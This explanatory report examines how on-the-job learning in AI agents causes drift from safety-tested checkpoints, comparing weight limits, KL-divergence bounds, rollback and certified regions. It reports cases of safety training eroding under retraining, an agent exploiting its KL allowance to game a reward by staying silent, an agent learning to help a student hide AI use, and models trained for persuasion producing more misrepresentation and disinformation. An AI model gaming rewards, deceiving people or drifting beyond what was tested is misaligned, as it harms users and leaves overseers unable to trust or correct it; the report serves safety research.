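# Bounded and unbounded on-the-job learning in AI agents: effects on safety and where the risks concentrate

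## How do AI agents learn on the job, and what makes that learning bounded?

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with little human help. Shivam's *AI in 2026* uses the example of booking a flight. A chatbot can explain how to do it, while an agent can search for flights, compare them, fill in the passenger's details and complete the booking once a person approves. In software work, an agent can examine code, find an error, write a fix and run the tests.

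Most agents run on a model that its developer trained, tested and then stopped changing. On-the-job learning, which researchers call continual learning, instead makes lasting changes to an agent while it is in use. This could let agents get better at a particular job, as a new employee does. It also makes safety testing less reliable, because developers usually test an agent before release and rely on the result afterwards, but an agent that keeps learning may stop behaving like the version that passed. How much this matters depends on how much the agent can change. Bounded learning would keep it within a set distance of the version that passed, while unbounded learning has no set limit. This distinction comes from *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a sequence of six posts that researchers at the group Aether published in 2026.

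### Weights, training and the tested checkpoint

A language model is a neural network, made up of many simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random, and training gradually adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its inputs. Whatever the model can do by itself is therefore stored in the weights. Further training, often guided by people's ratings, steers the model towards acceptable behaviour. The developer then releases the model and freezes the weights, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Praising an answer in a chat therefore doesn't change them.

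Developers freeze models for practical reasons. Training a network on something new tends to overwrite what it learned before. Researchers first saw this "catastrophic forgetting" in toy models more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large models. A model that learned from all user feedback would also be easy to corrupt, since hostile users could train it to produce racist output.

Frozen weights also make safety testing simpler. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one moment, and the tested checkpoint is the copy that was safety-tested before release. If nothing changes after release, the test results also apply to the product. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* calls this the frozen paradigm. It contrasts this with a continual paradigm, in which ordinary use makes the model differ from what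 the testers saw, without anyone deciding to update it. Drift is the difference in behaviour between the current agent and its tested checkpoint. Many safety methods assume there is no drift. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote talk for the CoLLAS conference, points out that much of the existing work on evaluation and alignment assumes a single static base model.

### One lesson in five places

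The Aether researchers count an agent as a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment (while people are using it). An update can change the agent's context window, memory bank, tools, surrounding software or weights. For example, a coding agent that spends a week at a payment-processing company might have to learn that the company's tests fail unless somebody resets the test database first.

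An agent can learn during a session from what is in its context window, the text that the model works from at any one moment. If tests fail because the database wasn't reset, an engineer can type in the reason, and the agent will reset the database before testing for the rest of the session. Some models can hold one to two million tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in this window. Two million tokens is about 25 novels, according to Transformer. When the session closes, the window empties and the agent loses the lesson. A window that stayed open for months would keep the lesson long enough to matter, though, and the Aether researchers accept very long contexts as a weak form of on-the-job learning.

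On Tuesday the engineer has to repeat herself, so she asks the agent to write the point down. The agent adds a line to its memory bank, a store outside the model from which the agent can load material into the context window. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the store can be as simple as a text file named CLAUDE.md. A memory bank can also hold compact sets of numbers that stand in for a document the model would otherwise have to read, as in a research method called Cartridges.

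By Wednesday the agent has written a short script that resets the database and runs the tests. The script becomes one of the agent's tools, the programs it can call. *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* (Wang, 2026) lists choosing the right tool as one way an agent can improve without a new model. But a badly built tool can make the agent permanently worse, and an agent with thousands of tools may pick the wrong one.

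Thursday's change is to the scaffold, the software that calls the model, supplies it with text and acts on its output. A new rule makes the scaffold run Wednesday's script before it submits any code, so the reset happens whatever text the model produces. Agents can make such changes themselves. SICA, a research system, edited its own code in response to benchmark scores and raised its success rate on SWE-Bench, a collection of real software faults, from 17% to 53%.

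Over the weekend, the developer gathers the week's sessions, scores them by outcome, and trains the model on them, which changes its weights. On Monday the agent resets the database with no note, script or rule to prompt it. Nobody can point to where the lesson is stored in the weights, and the same training run may also have changed the agent's behaviour in ways nobody asked for.

Specialists disagree about how much of this week counts as learning. Transformer reserves the word for changes to weights, and compares a chatbot that relies on saved notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body instead. Academic work has often been narrower still. According to *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025), the field has mostly studied models that learn one classification task after another, updating their weights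 while trying to avoid catastrophic forgetting. Among people who work on language models, the emphasis has shifted away from weight updates. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field now largely frames continual learning as a problem of managing context.

The broad Aether definition is better suited to questions of safety, because an agent that starts deleting the wrong files does the same harm whether the cause is a bad note or a change to its weights. The definition also treats whether an agent learns and how well it learns as separate questions. The Aether researchers consider an agent an effective continual learner to the extent that it updates constantly, gains useful knowledge efficiently and keeps its old abilities. Today's note-keeping agents qualify as learners but do poorly on these three criteria.

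### Two meanings of "bounded"

In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post of the sequence, the Aether researchers call updates unbounded if they can take an agent arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that went through extensive behavioural tests. Updates are bounded if they cannot take the agent beyond a set distance from that checkpoint, however long it keeps learning. The terms describe how far an agent could drift, so one with unbounded updates may in fact hardly drift at all, though nothing in its design prevents it from drifting further.

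The fourth post, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, uses "bounded" differently. It asks whether "a bounded agent that cannot undergo arbitrary weight updates" could do all the learning that jobs require. This definition restricts how the agent learns, whereas the third post's restricts the result of the learning, so an agent can meet either condition without meeting the other.

With its weekend retraining switched off, the coding agent counts as bounded in the fourth post's sense because its weights never change. But if it keeps adding notes, tools and scaffold rules for a year, nobody has limited how differently it may act by the end. SICA's gain shows how much an agent can change through its tools and scaffold alone. The frozen model and finite context window may put some ceiling on the agent's behavior, but a ceiling that nobody chose or measured is of little use to the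 person who has to vouch for the agent. Tools that reach other models or the open internet may also raise that ceiling.

In the reverse case, an agent's weights may change freely while its output stays close to the tested model's. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* sketches how this might work. The developer keeps the tested checkpoint alongside the learning agent and, as the agent writes, adds up the KL divergence between their predictions. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, in units called nats. Once the total passes a threshold, the tested checkpoint takes over the writing. The Aether researchers present this as an idea to explore and are unsure how promising it is.

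A recent experiment falls somewhere between the two. Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors took an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and retrain, and gave it access to its own 27 billion weights and to graded answers to practice maths problems. They switched off the ordinary training tools, so the model had to edit the weights directly. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session began from the original weights, which prevented edits from accumulating across sessions but did not limit the size of a single edit. The three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. The evidence is thin, because the experiment covered only one family of models and only maths problems, and no other group had replicated it as of late November.

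A small change to the weights can also cause a large change in behaviour. In a blog post of 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, edited 0.016% of a much smaller model's weights and raised that model's score on a 500-problem maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The size of the jump is less surprising because the edit repaired a known fault, but it still shows that capping the number of altered weights does not cap drift. The third post's definition is therefore more useful for safety. Developers learn from testing how one checkpoint behaves, and they can apply that knowledge to a later version only if it behaves much the same.

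### Who can read an update, and how many copies it reaches

The Aether researchers regard the risks of on-the-job learning as much more severe when updates are unbounded and inscrutable than when they are bounded and legible. Boundedness and legibility are separate properties, though they are easy to confuse because people can read notes but not weights. An update is legible if a person can read and edit it. Each line in an agent's memory file is legible, but thousands of them could together take the agent a long way from its tested checkpoint, so legible updates can still be unbounded. A weight change under a tight cap is bounded even though nobody can read it.

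Legibility also varies within a single agent. Notes in plain English lose some of their value if an opaque search picks which ones enter the context window, or if the model uses a note without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Weights may become somewhat easier to read. Takehi's group claimed that Astra worked out from the weights alone that a small network's job was to play the video game Pong. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher outside the project, thinks this ability probably emerged only because Astra's training had included earlier human-led experiments of the same kind. The models under study were also thousands of times smaller than Astra.

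Updates also differ in reach. A private update changes only the copy of the agent that learned, while a shared update reaches many running copies. The note about the database might sit on one engineer's laptop, or in a project folder that every copy in the company loads when it starts. The weekend's retraining might change the model for all customers, or for just one through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on that takes up about as much memory as a short phone video. Reach is separate from legibility, since such an add-on is private but inscrutable, while the project folder is shared but legible. A mistaken note in that folder can affect everyone's work instead of one engineer's. Of these combinations, the Aether researchers worry about opaque memory that many copies share.

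They also stress that all of these distinctions are spectrums. A cap on drift can be tight or so loose that it barely limits the agent, and an update can reach two copies, one firm or every user in the world. Whether people can undo an update is related to legibility but separate from it, because a developer who keeps old checkpoints can roll back a weight change that nobody understands.

### On-the-job learning in late 2026

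Agents that keep notes are already ordinary products. Claude Code saves its memories as text that users can edit freely, and Anthropic's Claude chatbot stores details of past conversations in a separate database. In October the coding company Cursor began a public test of Projects, a workspace in which a coordinating agent assigns tasks to others. Cursor says in *Cursor lance Projects en version bêta* that a project keeps its context over months of work and that its agents share that context. SpaceX had bought Cursor in August, and the product was renamed Grok Build on 30 November, as Engadget reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). In the command-line version, agents in the same session send one another findings and corrections, and the user can follow the exchange and step in, according to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026). These updates are shared within a small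 group, mostly in text that a person can read.

Several companies now sell assistants that run around the clock, including OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse. *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (ETV Bharat, 2026) describes November releases that let a dot use several of its owner's computers and let Muse run on watches. An assistant can run continuously and work across more devices without learning from the work it has done.

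Fewer firms retrain weights on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trained its coding model on users' reactions and shipped a new version as often as every five hours. The account predates the change of name and does not establish what Grok Build does today. Trajectory, a startup with 18 employees, sells retraining as a service. A business connects an open-weight model to its own application and collects feedback on the model's work, which Trajectory uses to retrain the model. UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round* lists Harvey and Rogo among the customers, and contract analysis and company valuation among the tasks. Michael Elabd, one of the founders, argues that human involvement makes this safer than fully autonomous self-improvement. His argument addresses who steers the training, but not how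 far a model may change from its starting point after many rounds.

The large laboratories have announced more than they have put on sale. In August 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that his company had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas later predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. With 2026 nearly over, the systems on the market still fall well short of that. They are agents that keep notes and specialised models that their owners retrain in rounds.

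Google's researchers have published the most detailed plans for learning in the weights. Their Titans design, from December 2024, attaches a small memory module to a frozen model, and the module adjusts its own weights when the input is surprising. Nested Learning followed in November 2025, with blocks of memory that update at different speeds. On 27 October 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni described a method they call sleep. While awake, the model holds new information in fast, short-term components. It then stops taking input, moves that information into reserved groups of dormant weights, and trains on examples it generates. In tests, the model learned new languages one after another with almost no loss on the earlier ones, whereas standard retraining caused it to forget them.

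Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains that the sleep method keeps to a fixed architecture and training rules written by people, so it is not a model improving itself unsupervised, as many have read it. The method is therefore bounded in the looser sense, since the weights cannot change in just any way. However, these rules alone are not enough to determine how far the model could move from its tested checkpoint after a hundred rounds of sleep. Sleep is still at the research stage, as are the direct weight edits by Fan's and Takehi's groups.

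The Aether researchers think it somewhat unlikely that companies will sell agents with unbounded, opaque updates to the general public. They are less sure about internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. They think much depends on how much better agents perform with unbounded updates than with bounded ones. If the difference is large and open-weight developers release unbounded agents first, companies that had planned to keep updates bounded would have a commercial reason to abandon that plan.

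## What does a limit on updates guarantee?

A developer who promises to keep updates bounded has to decide what to measure, such as how far the weights move, how many parameters training may adjust, or how differently the agent behaves. Suppose a company's agent deletes files without permission in 0.1% of its tasks, and safety testers have accepted this rate. After an update, the company needs to know how high the rate could have climbed. Only some limits on updates put a useful ceiling on it.

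### Limits on the weights

A developer can treat two versions of a model as points, with one coordinate for each weight, and calculate the distance between them. This takes little compute because neither version has to be run. But the distance is a poor predictor of how differently the two versions behave, because some weights affect behaviour far more than others.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, retrained it on the digits alone, and measured how much it had forgotten about the clothing. The total change in the weights accounted for only 34% of the variation in forgetting across runs. More refined measures of weight change accounted for up to 58%, while the KL divergence between the old and new networks' predictions accounted for 96%. Forgetting sometimes followed a small change in the weights and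 was sometimes absent after a large one.

A small change to a model's weights can also undo its safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier research that places a well-behaved model in a "safety basin", a region of weight space where the model refuses harmful requests. Refusals collapse abruptly at the basin's edge. A limit on how far the weights can move would protect them only if someone had first located the edge in every direction that training might take.

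Another option is to restrict the number of trainable parameters, the values that training may adjust. LoRA, the add-on method described earlier, works this way. A language model stores its weights in large grids called matrices, and a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million of them. LoRA freezes this matrix, W, and trains two thin ones, B and A, whose product it adds to the original:

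W′ = W + BA

B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r is the adapter's rank. At rank 32, the adapter contains 262,144 trainable numbers, about 1.6% as many as the matrix it modifies.

A low rank restricts the directions in which the matrix can change, but not the size of the change. Multiplying every number in B by a thousand makes the change a thousand times larger without changing its rank. The restriction on direction also weakens when updates are repeated. In one experiment, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) merges a trained rank-32 adapter into the model and attaches a new one for the next round. The experiment aims to steer a deliberately misaligned model back towards good behaviour, but a company could use the same procedure to retrain its agent every week. Two rank-32 changes can add up to a change of rank 64, and after 128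 rounds the total could be any change to the matrix in the example.

Even a few rounds of training with small adapters can undo a good deal of safety training. Bach and colleagues retrained three open-weight models with rank-32 adapters on four datasets in turn, none containing malicious examples: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Before retraining, two of the models, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, complied with 2.1% and 3.2% of the harmful requests in a standard test. Their rates averaged 36.7% and 44.2% over the stages of retraining, though they varied widely from stage to stage.

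### Limits on behaviour

KL divergence avoids the detour through the weights and compares what two agents do. For an updated agent P and a tested checkpoint Q, the formula is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

where x runs over everything the agent might do in a task. The fraction shows how many times likelier the updated agent is to do x than the tested one. The formula takes the logarithm of each fraction and averages the results, giving most weight to what the updated agent does most often. Two agents that behave identically have a KL divergence of zero. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, offer a helpful interpretation. Imagine an observer who watches the updated agent without knowing which version it is. The KL divergence is the amount of evidence that the observer can expect to gather for the right answer.

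Suppose the company limits KL(new‖tested) to 0.02 nats per task, and the mix of tasks stays the same. Pinsker's inequality converts this into a limit on the probability of any event A:

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √( KL(P‖Q) / 2 )

The right-hand side comes to √0.01, or 0.1. The limit therefore guarantees only that the rate of unauthorised deletions rose by no more than ten percentage points, from 0.1% to at most 10.1%.

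Pinsker's inequality is so pessimistic here because it ignores how rare the act was to begin with. A sharper calculation sorts everything the agent might do into two outcomes, deleting files without permission and not doing so. Grouping outcomes in this way can never increase the KL divergence, so the new rate p and the tested rate q must satisfy

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ) ≤ 0.02

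With q at 0.001, p can be at most about 0.012, so the company can now promise a rate of no more than about 1.2%. That is much better than 10.1% but still twelve times the rate the testers accepted.

To protect against rare acts, the company could instead cap the probability ratio. Under a cap of e^0.1, no action can become more than about 1.105 times as likely as it was for the tested checkpoint, so the deletion rate can rise only to 0.11%.

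The ratio cap is in some respects looser than the company's limit on KL divergence. An agent could give up 9.5% of what the tested agent used to do, do everything else proportionally more often, and still satisfy the cap, even though its KL divergence would be 0.1 nats, five times the company's limit. The cap is stricter about rare actions because it applies to every action separately, whereas KL divergence is an average that barely changes when something rare becomes much more frequent. Unfortunately, the cap restricts rare good actions, including new skills that the tested agent hardly ever got right, as firmly as rare bad ones.

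The order of the two agents in KL(new‖tested) also matters. If the tested agent never performs some act, any chance that the updated agent will perform it makes this divergence infinite, so a finite limit rules the act out. KL(tested‖new) instead averages over the tested agent's behaviour, so the same limit of 0.02 nats would let the updated agent perform such an act almost 2% of the time. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL(tested‖new), so their results support KL divergence as a measure of change but do not directly test the company's limit.

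### Thirty daily updates

An agent that learns on the job goes through many updates. Suppose a company updates its agent every day for thirty days and checks each new version against the previous day's. Even if every update passes, the guarantees weaken quickly as the updates accumulate.

With the ratio cap, the daily factors of e^0.1 multiply. Over thirty days they make e^3, or about 20, so the deletion rate could reach 2%. With Pinsker's inequality, the daily allowances of ten percentage points add up. By the tenth day they total 100 points, so the bound no longer rules out any change.

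The two-outcome calculation gives little more assurance. If every day's allowance goes towards making deletions more likely, the deletion rate can reach 1.2% after one day, 4% after two, about 50% after eight and 100% on the sixteenth. Ordinary training would be unlikely to push so consistently in one direction, but a guarantee has to cover this worst case. An agent whose rewards happen to favour deleting files might also receive much the same push every day.

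If the company compares every version with the tested checkpoint instead, the thirtieth update is under the same limit as the first.

| Limit and calculation | Highest deletion rate after one update | After 30 updates, each compared with the day before | After 30 updates, each compared with the tested checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL of 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality | 10.1% | No guarantee | 10.1% |
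| KL of 0.02 nats, two-outcome calculation | 1.2% | No guarantee | 1.2% |
| Ratio cap of e^0.1 | 0.11% | 2.0% | 0.11% |

The reference point therefore matters as much as the size of the limit. After a month, a loose limit on change from the tested checkpoint can guarantee more than a strict limit on change from the previous day's version. Only the first limit makes updates bounded in the sense used here, because under the second the agent can still move far from the checkpoint, only more slowly. A developer who says only that each update is small omits the more important information, which is whether the total change since testing is limited.

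KL divergence has a further weakness when a developer compares a new agent with a trusted one through an intermediate model. Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so two towns that each lie within ten miles of a third are at most twenty miles apart. Cohen and colleagues point out that KL divergence doesn't obey it. In their example, a trusted agent never performs a certain act, while a base model and a new agent both perform it very occasionally. The trusted and new agents each have a tiny KL divergence from the base model, but KL(new‖trusted) is infinite. Showing that both agents are close to the base model therefore doesn't guarantee that the new agent is close to the trusted one.

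### Rollback

Rollback offers the simplest guarantee, because restoring the tested checkpoint brings drift back to zero, whatever happened in between. Frequent rollbacks also limit how much small changes can accumulate. If the company resets its agent every seven days, the daily ratio caps multiply to at most e^0.7, or about 2, so the deletion rate stays at or below 0.2%.

The guarantee applies only if the company restores everything that shaped the agent's behaviour. An agent with its original weights may still load a month of bad notes, call tools that a later version wrote, or run inside an altered scaffold. Rollback also can't recover deleted files without backups or withdraw an email that the agent has sent. If the company resets the agent only after noticing a problem, resets offer no protection from problems that nobody notices. Resetting on a fixed schedule doesn't depend on noticing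 problems, but it regularly discards useful lessons along with harmful ones.

### Certified regions of weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, try to identify in advance which updates are safe. They look for a region of weight space around the current model in which every point meets a chosen requirement. Training can then use any method and any data. If an update lands outside the region, the developer moves it to the nearest point inside. The region stays fixed, so repeated updates cannot drift away as they can in the daily example.

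In the simplest version, the region is a box with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. No one could test every combination of weights in the box, so the method sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its input is 10, their product lies between 4 and 6. Repeating this through every layer gives a worst-case score for the whole box. The method enlarges the box while the worst case still meets the requirement. If the model later has to preserve its performance on several tasks, the developer computes a region for each task and keeps the weights within the overlap.

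The ranges widen as they pass through the layers. In a deep network, the worst case soon becomes far worse than anything that would really happen, so the method shrinks the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that this can leave the early layers effectively frozen, so their experiments certify small networks or the last layer of larger ones. In the test with language models, they trained only a final classifier that sorts text into hateful and harmless. After they updated it on new collections of posts, it kept a certified minimum accuracy on the original collection, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on the new one. Certifying a whole agent, which writes its own text and calls tools, is much harder.

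Even for small networks, a large safe region may leave little room to learn a new task. In a handwritten-digit test, networks confined to a basic certified region reached an average accuracy of 20% on a second task. Using sample data from that task to choose which weights to leave free raised the average to 73%. Such samples are hardest to get when nobody knows the next task, which is also when on-the-job learning is most useful.

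The certificate also covers only the specified requirement. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used average accuracy, which could stay high while a rare and serious failure became ten times as common. A developer could use the rate of the harmful act instead, but would have to estimate it from a finite number of cases. Under one of the paper's formulas, estimating that rate to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence requires about 1.5 million cases. Other statistical methods need far fewer when the act is very rare, but none can certify safety against a harm that the tests don't include.

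### What an agent can do within its limit

The worked example assumed that the tested rate was known. Cohen and colleagues studied an agent that is trained to pursue a reward under a KL limit and searches for the best way to use that limit. The limit restricts how far the agent can depart from a base model that has learned to imitate trusted people. Many developers train language models in roughly this way, rewarding good answers and penalising departures from an earlier model.

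The theoretical argument concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every explanation that the evidence hasn't ruled out and treats simpler ones as more likely. Suppose the trusted people have never seen a certain event, such as a complete failure of the company's network. The imitator has no evidence about how they would react, so it must give some probability to the idea that they would carry on as usual until the network failed and then do whatever earned the most reward. That idea is strange, but its probability isn't negligible because it is short to describe. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then switch to that behaviour with only a modest increase in its KL divergence from the imitator, even if the trusted people would never have acted that way.

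A KL limit has to be fairly tight to stop an agent from exploiting simple events that have never happened before, and collecting more training data does almost nothing to loosen this requirement. The imitator would learn how people respond to more events, but there would always be simple events that had not happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows extraordinarily slowly over time.

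They also ran an experiment in which the agent played a teacher in a written conversation and Mixtral, an open-weight language model, played the student. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and that score was the agent's reward. Over a whole conversation, the agent could depart from Mixtral's normal behaviour by at most 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. This was a hard limit, unlike the usual penalty, which an agent can outweigh with enough reward.

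The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half marks. A long silent exchange therefore reliably earned reward. Switching to silence used up much of the allowance early on, but continuing used little more, because a language model assigns high probability to the continuation of an established pattern. With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent could reliably stay silent, and with 10 it had moderate success. Another model compared the transcripts and chose the original Mixtral teacher over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

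These were only a few runs with a model that was already behind the best systems in 2024, and a silent teacher is a mild failure. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their systems were too weak to show the full failure that the theory predicts. The central mechanism did appear, however. A one-off divergence produced a lasting change in behaviour, and silence was no less frequent in longer conversations under the same limit. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total divergence over everything an agent does, because an average per word or per task can look reassuringly small.

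In the deletion example, raising the probability of deletion from 0.1% to certainty uses ln(1,000), or about 6.9 nats. An agent with an average allowance of 0.02 nats per task could therefore behave exactly as tested in 344 tasks out of 345 and delete the files in the remaining one. Its overall deletion rate would be about 0.4%, well within the limit, but the extra deletions might all occur in one recognisable situation that the testers had never tried.

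A company that measures drift from its tested checkpoint avoids one of the problems that Cohen and colleagues describe, because it isn't relying on an imitation of someone it trusts. But it trusts the checkpoint based on a limited number of tests, and a KL limit keeps the agent close to the checkpoint's actual behaviour, including unlikely behaviour that nobody saw. Under a limit of 10 nats, an agent can go from taking an action with a probability of one in 22,000 to taking it every time. A thousand test tasks would have less than a 5% chance of revealing that action even once.

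Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base model that considers several plausible accounts of what the trusted person might do and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Where the accounts differ, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. This happens most often in unfamiliar situations. If the true account is among those considered, an agent that stays close to this model is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the trusted person. The proposal answers the theoretical objection, but in 2024 nobody had a practical way to build such a model.

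### Training methods that reduce drift

Developers can also try to prevent harmful drift during training instead of only checking for it afterwards. Bach and colleagues do this by choosing training examples based on their gradients, which indicate how strongly each example would change the model's weights. The largest gradients tend to come from examples where the desired answer is very different from what the safety-trained model would write. Short answers to classification questions are a common case, because such models tend to write at length.

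In an initial comparison, Bach and colleagues trained models on equal-sized sets of high-gradient, mid-gradient or random examples. The high-gradient examples moved the models back towards their behaviour before safety training and weakened refusals the most. The full method therefore discards examples with unusual errors, computes gradients for the rest, and trains on the fifth of the batch with gradients closest to the middle. In the four-dataset test, this reduced compliance with harmful requests from 36.7% to 10.2% for Qwen2.5, from 44.2% to 18.3% for LLaMA-3.1 and from 16.6% to 6.0% for Qwen3. The method increased computation by 51%. It improved performance on the new tasks for the two Qwen models but not for LLaMA-3.1.

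In the same experiment, KL penalties as developers commonly use them worked poorly. Penalising divergence from the safety-trained model reduced compliance only to 33.5% for Qwen2.5 and 43.6% for LLaMA-3.1, and Qwen3 did slightly worse than with no penalty. This doesn't contradict the guarantees in the worked example, because a penalty discourages drift without setting a maximum. The penalties may have worked poorly because a model can stay close to the safety-trained model on mathematics and medical questions and still drift on requests for help with a crime. A developer who wants to limit drift in refusals probably has to measure it on prompts that call for refusal.

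*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called coupled weight and activation constraints. The method first runs the original model on harmful requests that it correctly refuses, and records the internal signals, or activations, that enter selected layers. It then permits only weight changes that leave those layers' responses to these activations almost unaltered. This isn't enough by itself, because earlier layers may begin to produce different activations. The method therefore also identifies internal features associated with refusal, and penalises training when they shift.

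Peng and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion weights on three ordinary tasks. After standard retraining, a classifier judged between 42% and 66% of responses to malicious prompts unsafe, depending on the model. With both constraints, the unsafe share fell to between 10% and 24%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the new tasks. When half of one model's training data was harmful, the unsafe share was 31% with the constraints and 82% after standard retraining. The protection weakened when training took larger steps, and the unsafe share reached 68% in one test. The method's mathematical argument uses an approximation for small changes, so it doesn't offer a guarantee over many rounds of learning. Peng and colleagues also tested mainly blunt harmful requests and left subtler violations to future research.

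Some training methods cause less drift than others, even without a penalty for it. Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates answers from an outside source, with reinforcement learning, in which it tries its own answers and training strengthens the ones that succeed. They retrained a small language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. When the two methods reached similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the old abilities, although the reward did not penalize drift.

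Reinforcement learning also differs from imitation by using wrong answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether this was the reason. They found that learning from the model's own outputs mattered, while using wrong answers made little difference. Training on its own outputs can strengthen only answers that the model already gives sometimes, whereas an outside source may supply answers that it would almost never produce. When many ways of answering are equally correct, reinforcement learning tends towards those closest to what the model already does. In the digit experiment, imitation did even better than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct answers that required the least change.

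This gives developers a reason to let agents learn from their own attempts, but it doesn't limit how far the agents can drift. In the language-model experiments, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting, a looser relationship than in the small network. The tests of old abilities mostly covered knowledge, reasoning and coding, and none covered refusals. A tendency towards the nearest successful behaviour also offers little reassurance when the reward is faulty, as Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher shows.

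An agent that does the job well may also be far from the tested one. If the tested agent succeeds at a job 1% of the time, an agent that always succeeds must diverge from it by at least ln(100), or about 4.6 nats. The company's limit of 0.02 nats per task would let the success rate rise only to about 3.6%. A developer who wants the agent to become good at that job has to allow much more divergence on it, and needs some other reason to believe that the agent will not use that room to change in other ways.

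## How can unrestricted learning change an agent's behaviour and goals?

Unrestricted learning does harm only if something pushes the agent in a bad direction. In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the Aether researchers describe three ways this could happen. An agent's job may reward behaviour that its developer would never have trained on purpose. An agent may reason about its conflicting goals and resolve the conflict in a way nobody expected. A goal that one copy of an agent acquires may also spread to other copies through shared memory or weights. Experiments support the first idea fairly well, but the other two still rest mainly on argument.

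A goal here is an outcome that an agent tends to bring about across many situations. The word doesn't imply that the agent wants anything the way a person does.

### The job becomes the training objective

Before release, a developer chooses a model's training tasks, and can drop any that reward cheating and mix in examples of honest and careful behaviour. Once an agent learns from its work, customers supply most of the tasks, and by default nobody selects them with safety in mind. Each update strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, so the agent gradually becomes more like one that scores well at that job. The Aether researchers compare this to how work changes people. Staff who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and people in sales often get better at manipulating others.

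*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns everyday conversation into training data. A judge, here a second copy of the same small language model, scores each response by what the user does next. A request to try again counts against the response, and thanks count in its favour. If the user explains the mistake, for example by writing that the agent should have checked a file first, the judge condenses the explanation into a hint. Training then moves the agent towards what it would have written if it had seen the hint. The agent's weights change after every 16 scored samples, and no developer picks the examples.

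In one of their tests, a larger language model played a student who wanted help with maths homework but didn't want to appear to have used AI. The student asked for a revision whenever an answer contained giveaways such as bold text, numbered lists or a boxed result. The agent passed once its first answer satisfied the student in three sessions in a row. With the student as its only user, it needed 19.2 sessions on average. When the same agent also learned from a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading and a teacher who wanted friendly comments, it needed 11.6 sessions with the student.

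The agent therefore learned to help a student hide something from the people whose marking it was also learning to do. Whether this counts as misbehaviour is debatable, since the agent did what its user asked and leaving out bold text does little harm. More worryingly, each score came from whoever the agent was serving at the time, so the training gave no weight to anyone else's interests. The test measured speed, not whether the agent also became more likely to deceive people in other ways.

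### Sales, votes and engagement

Some jobs reward deception more directly. El and Zou (2025, *Moloch's Bargain*) trained two open-weight models, Qwen3 and Llama-3.1, each with about 8 billion weights, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote competing versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. In one training method, the model learned to imitate the winning version and the reasoning that led to it. In a second, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

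El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new items for each task and used another language model to look for harmful content. The table gives results for the second training method. A trained model that was no better than its untrained version would win 50% of contests against it.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Type of harmful content | Rate before training | Rate after training |
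|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation of the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation of the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
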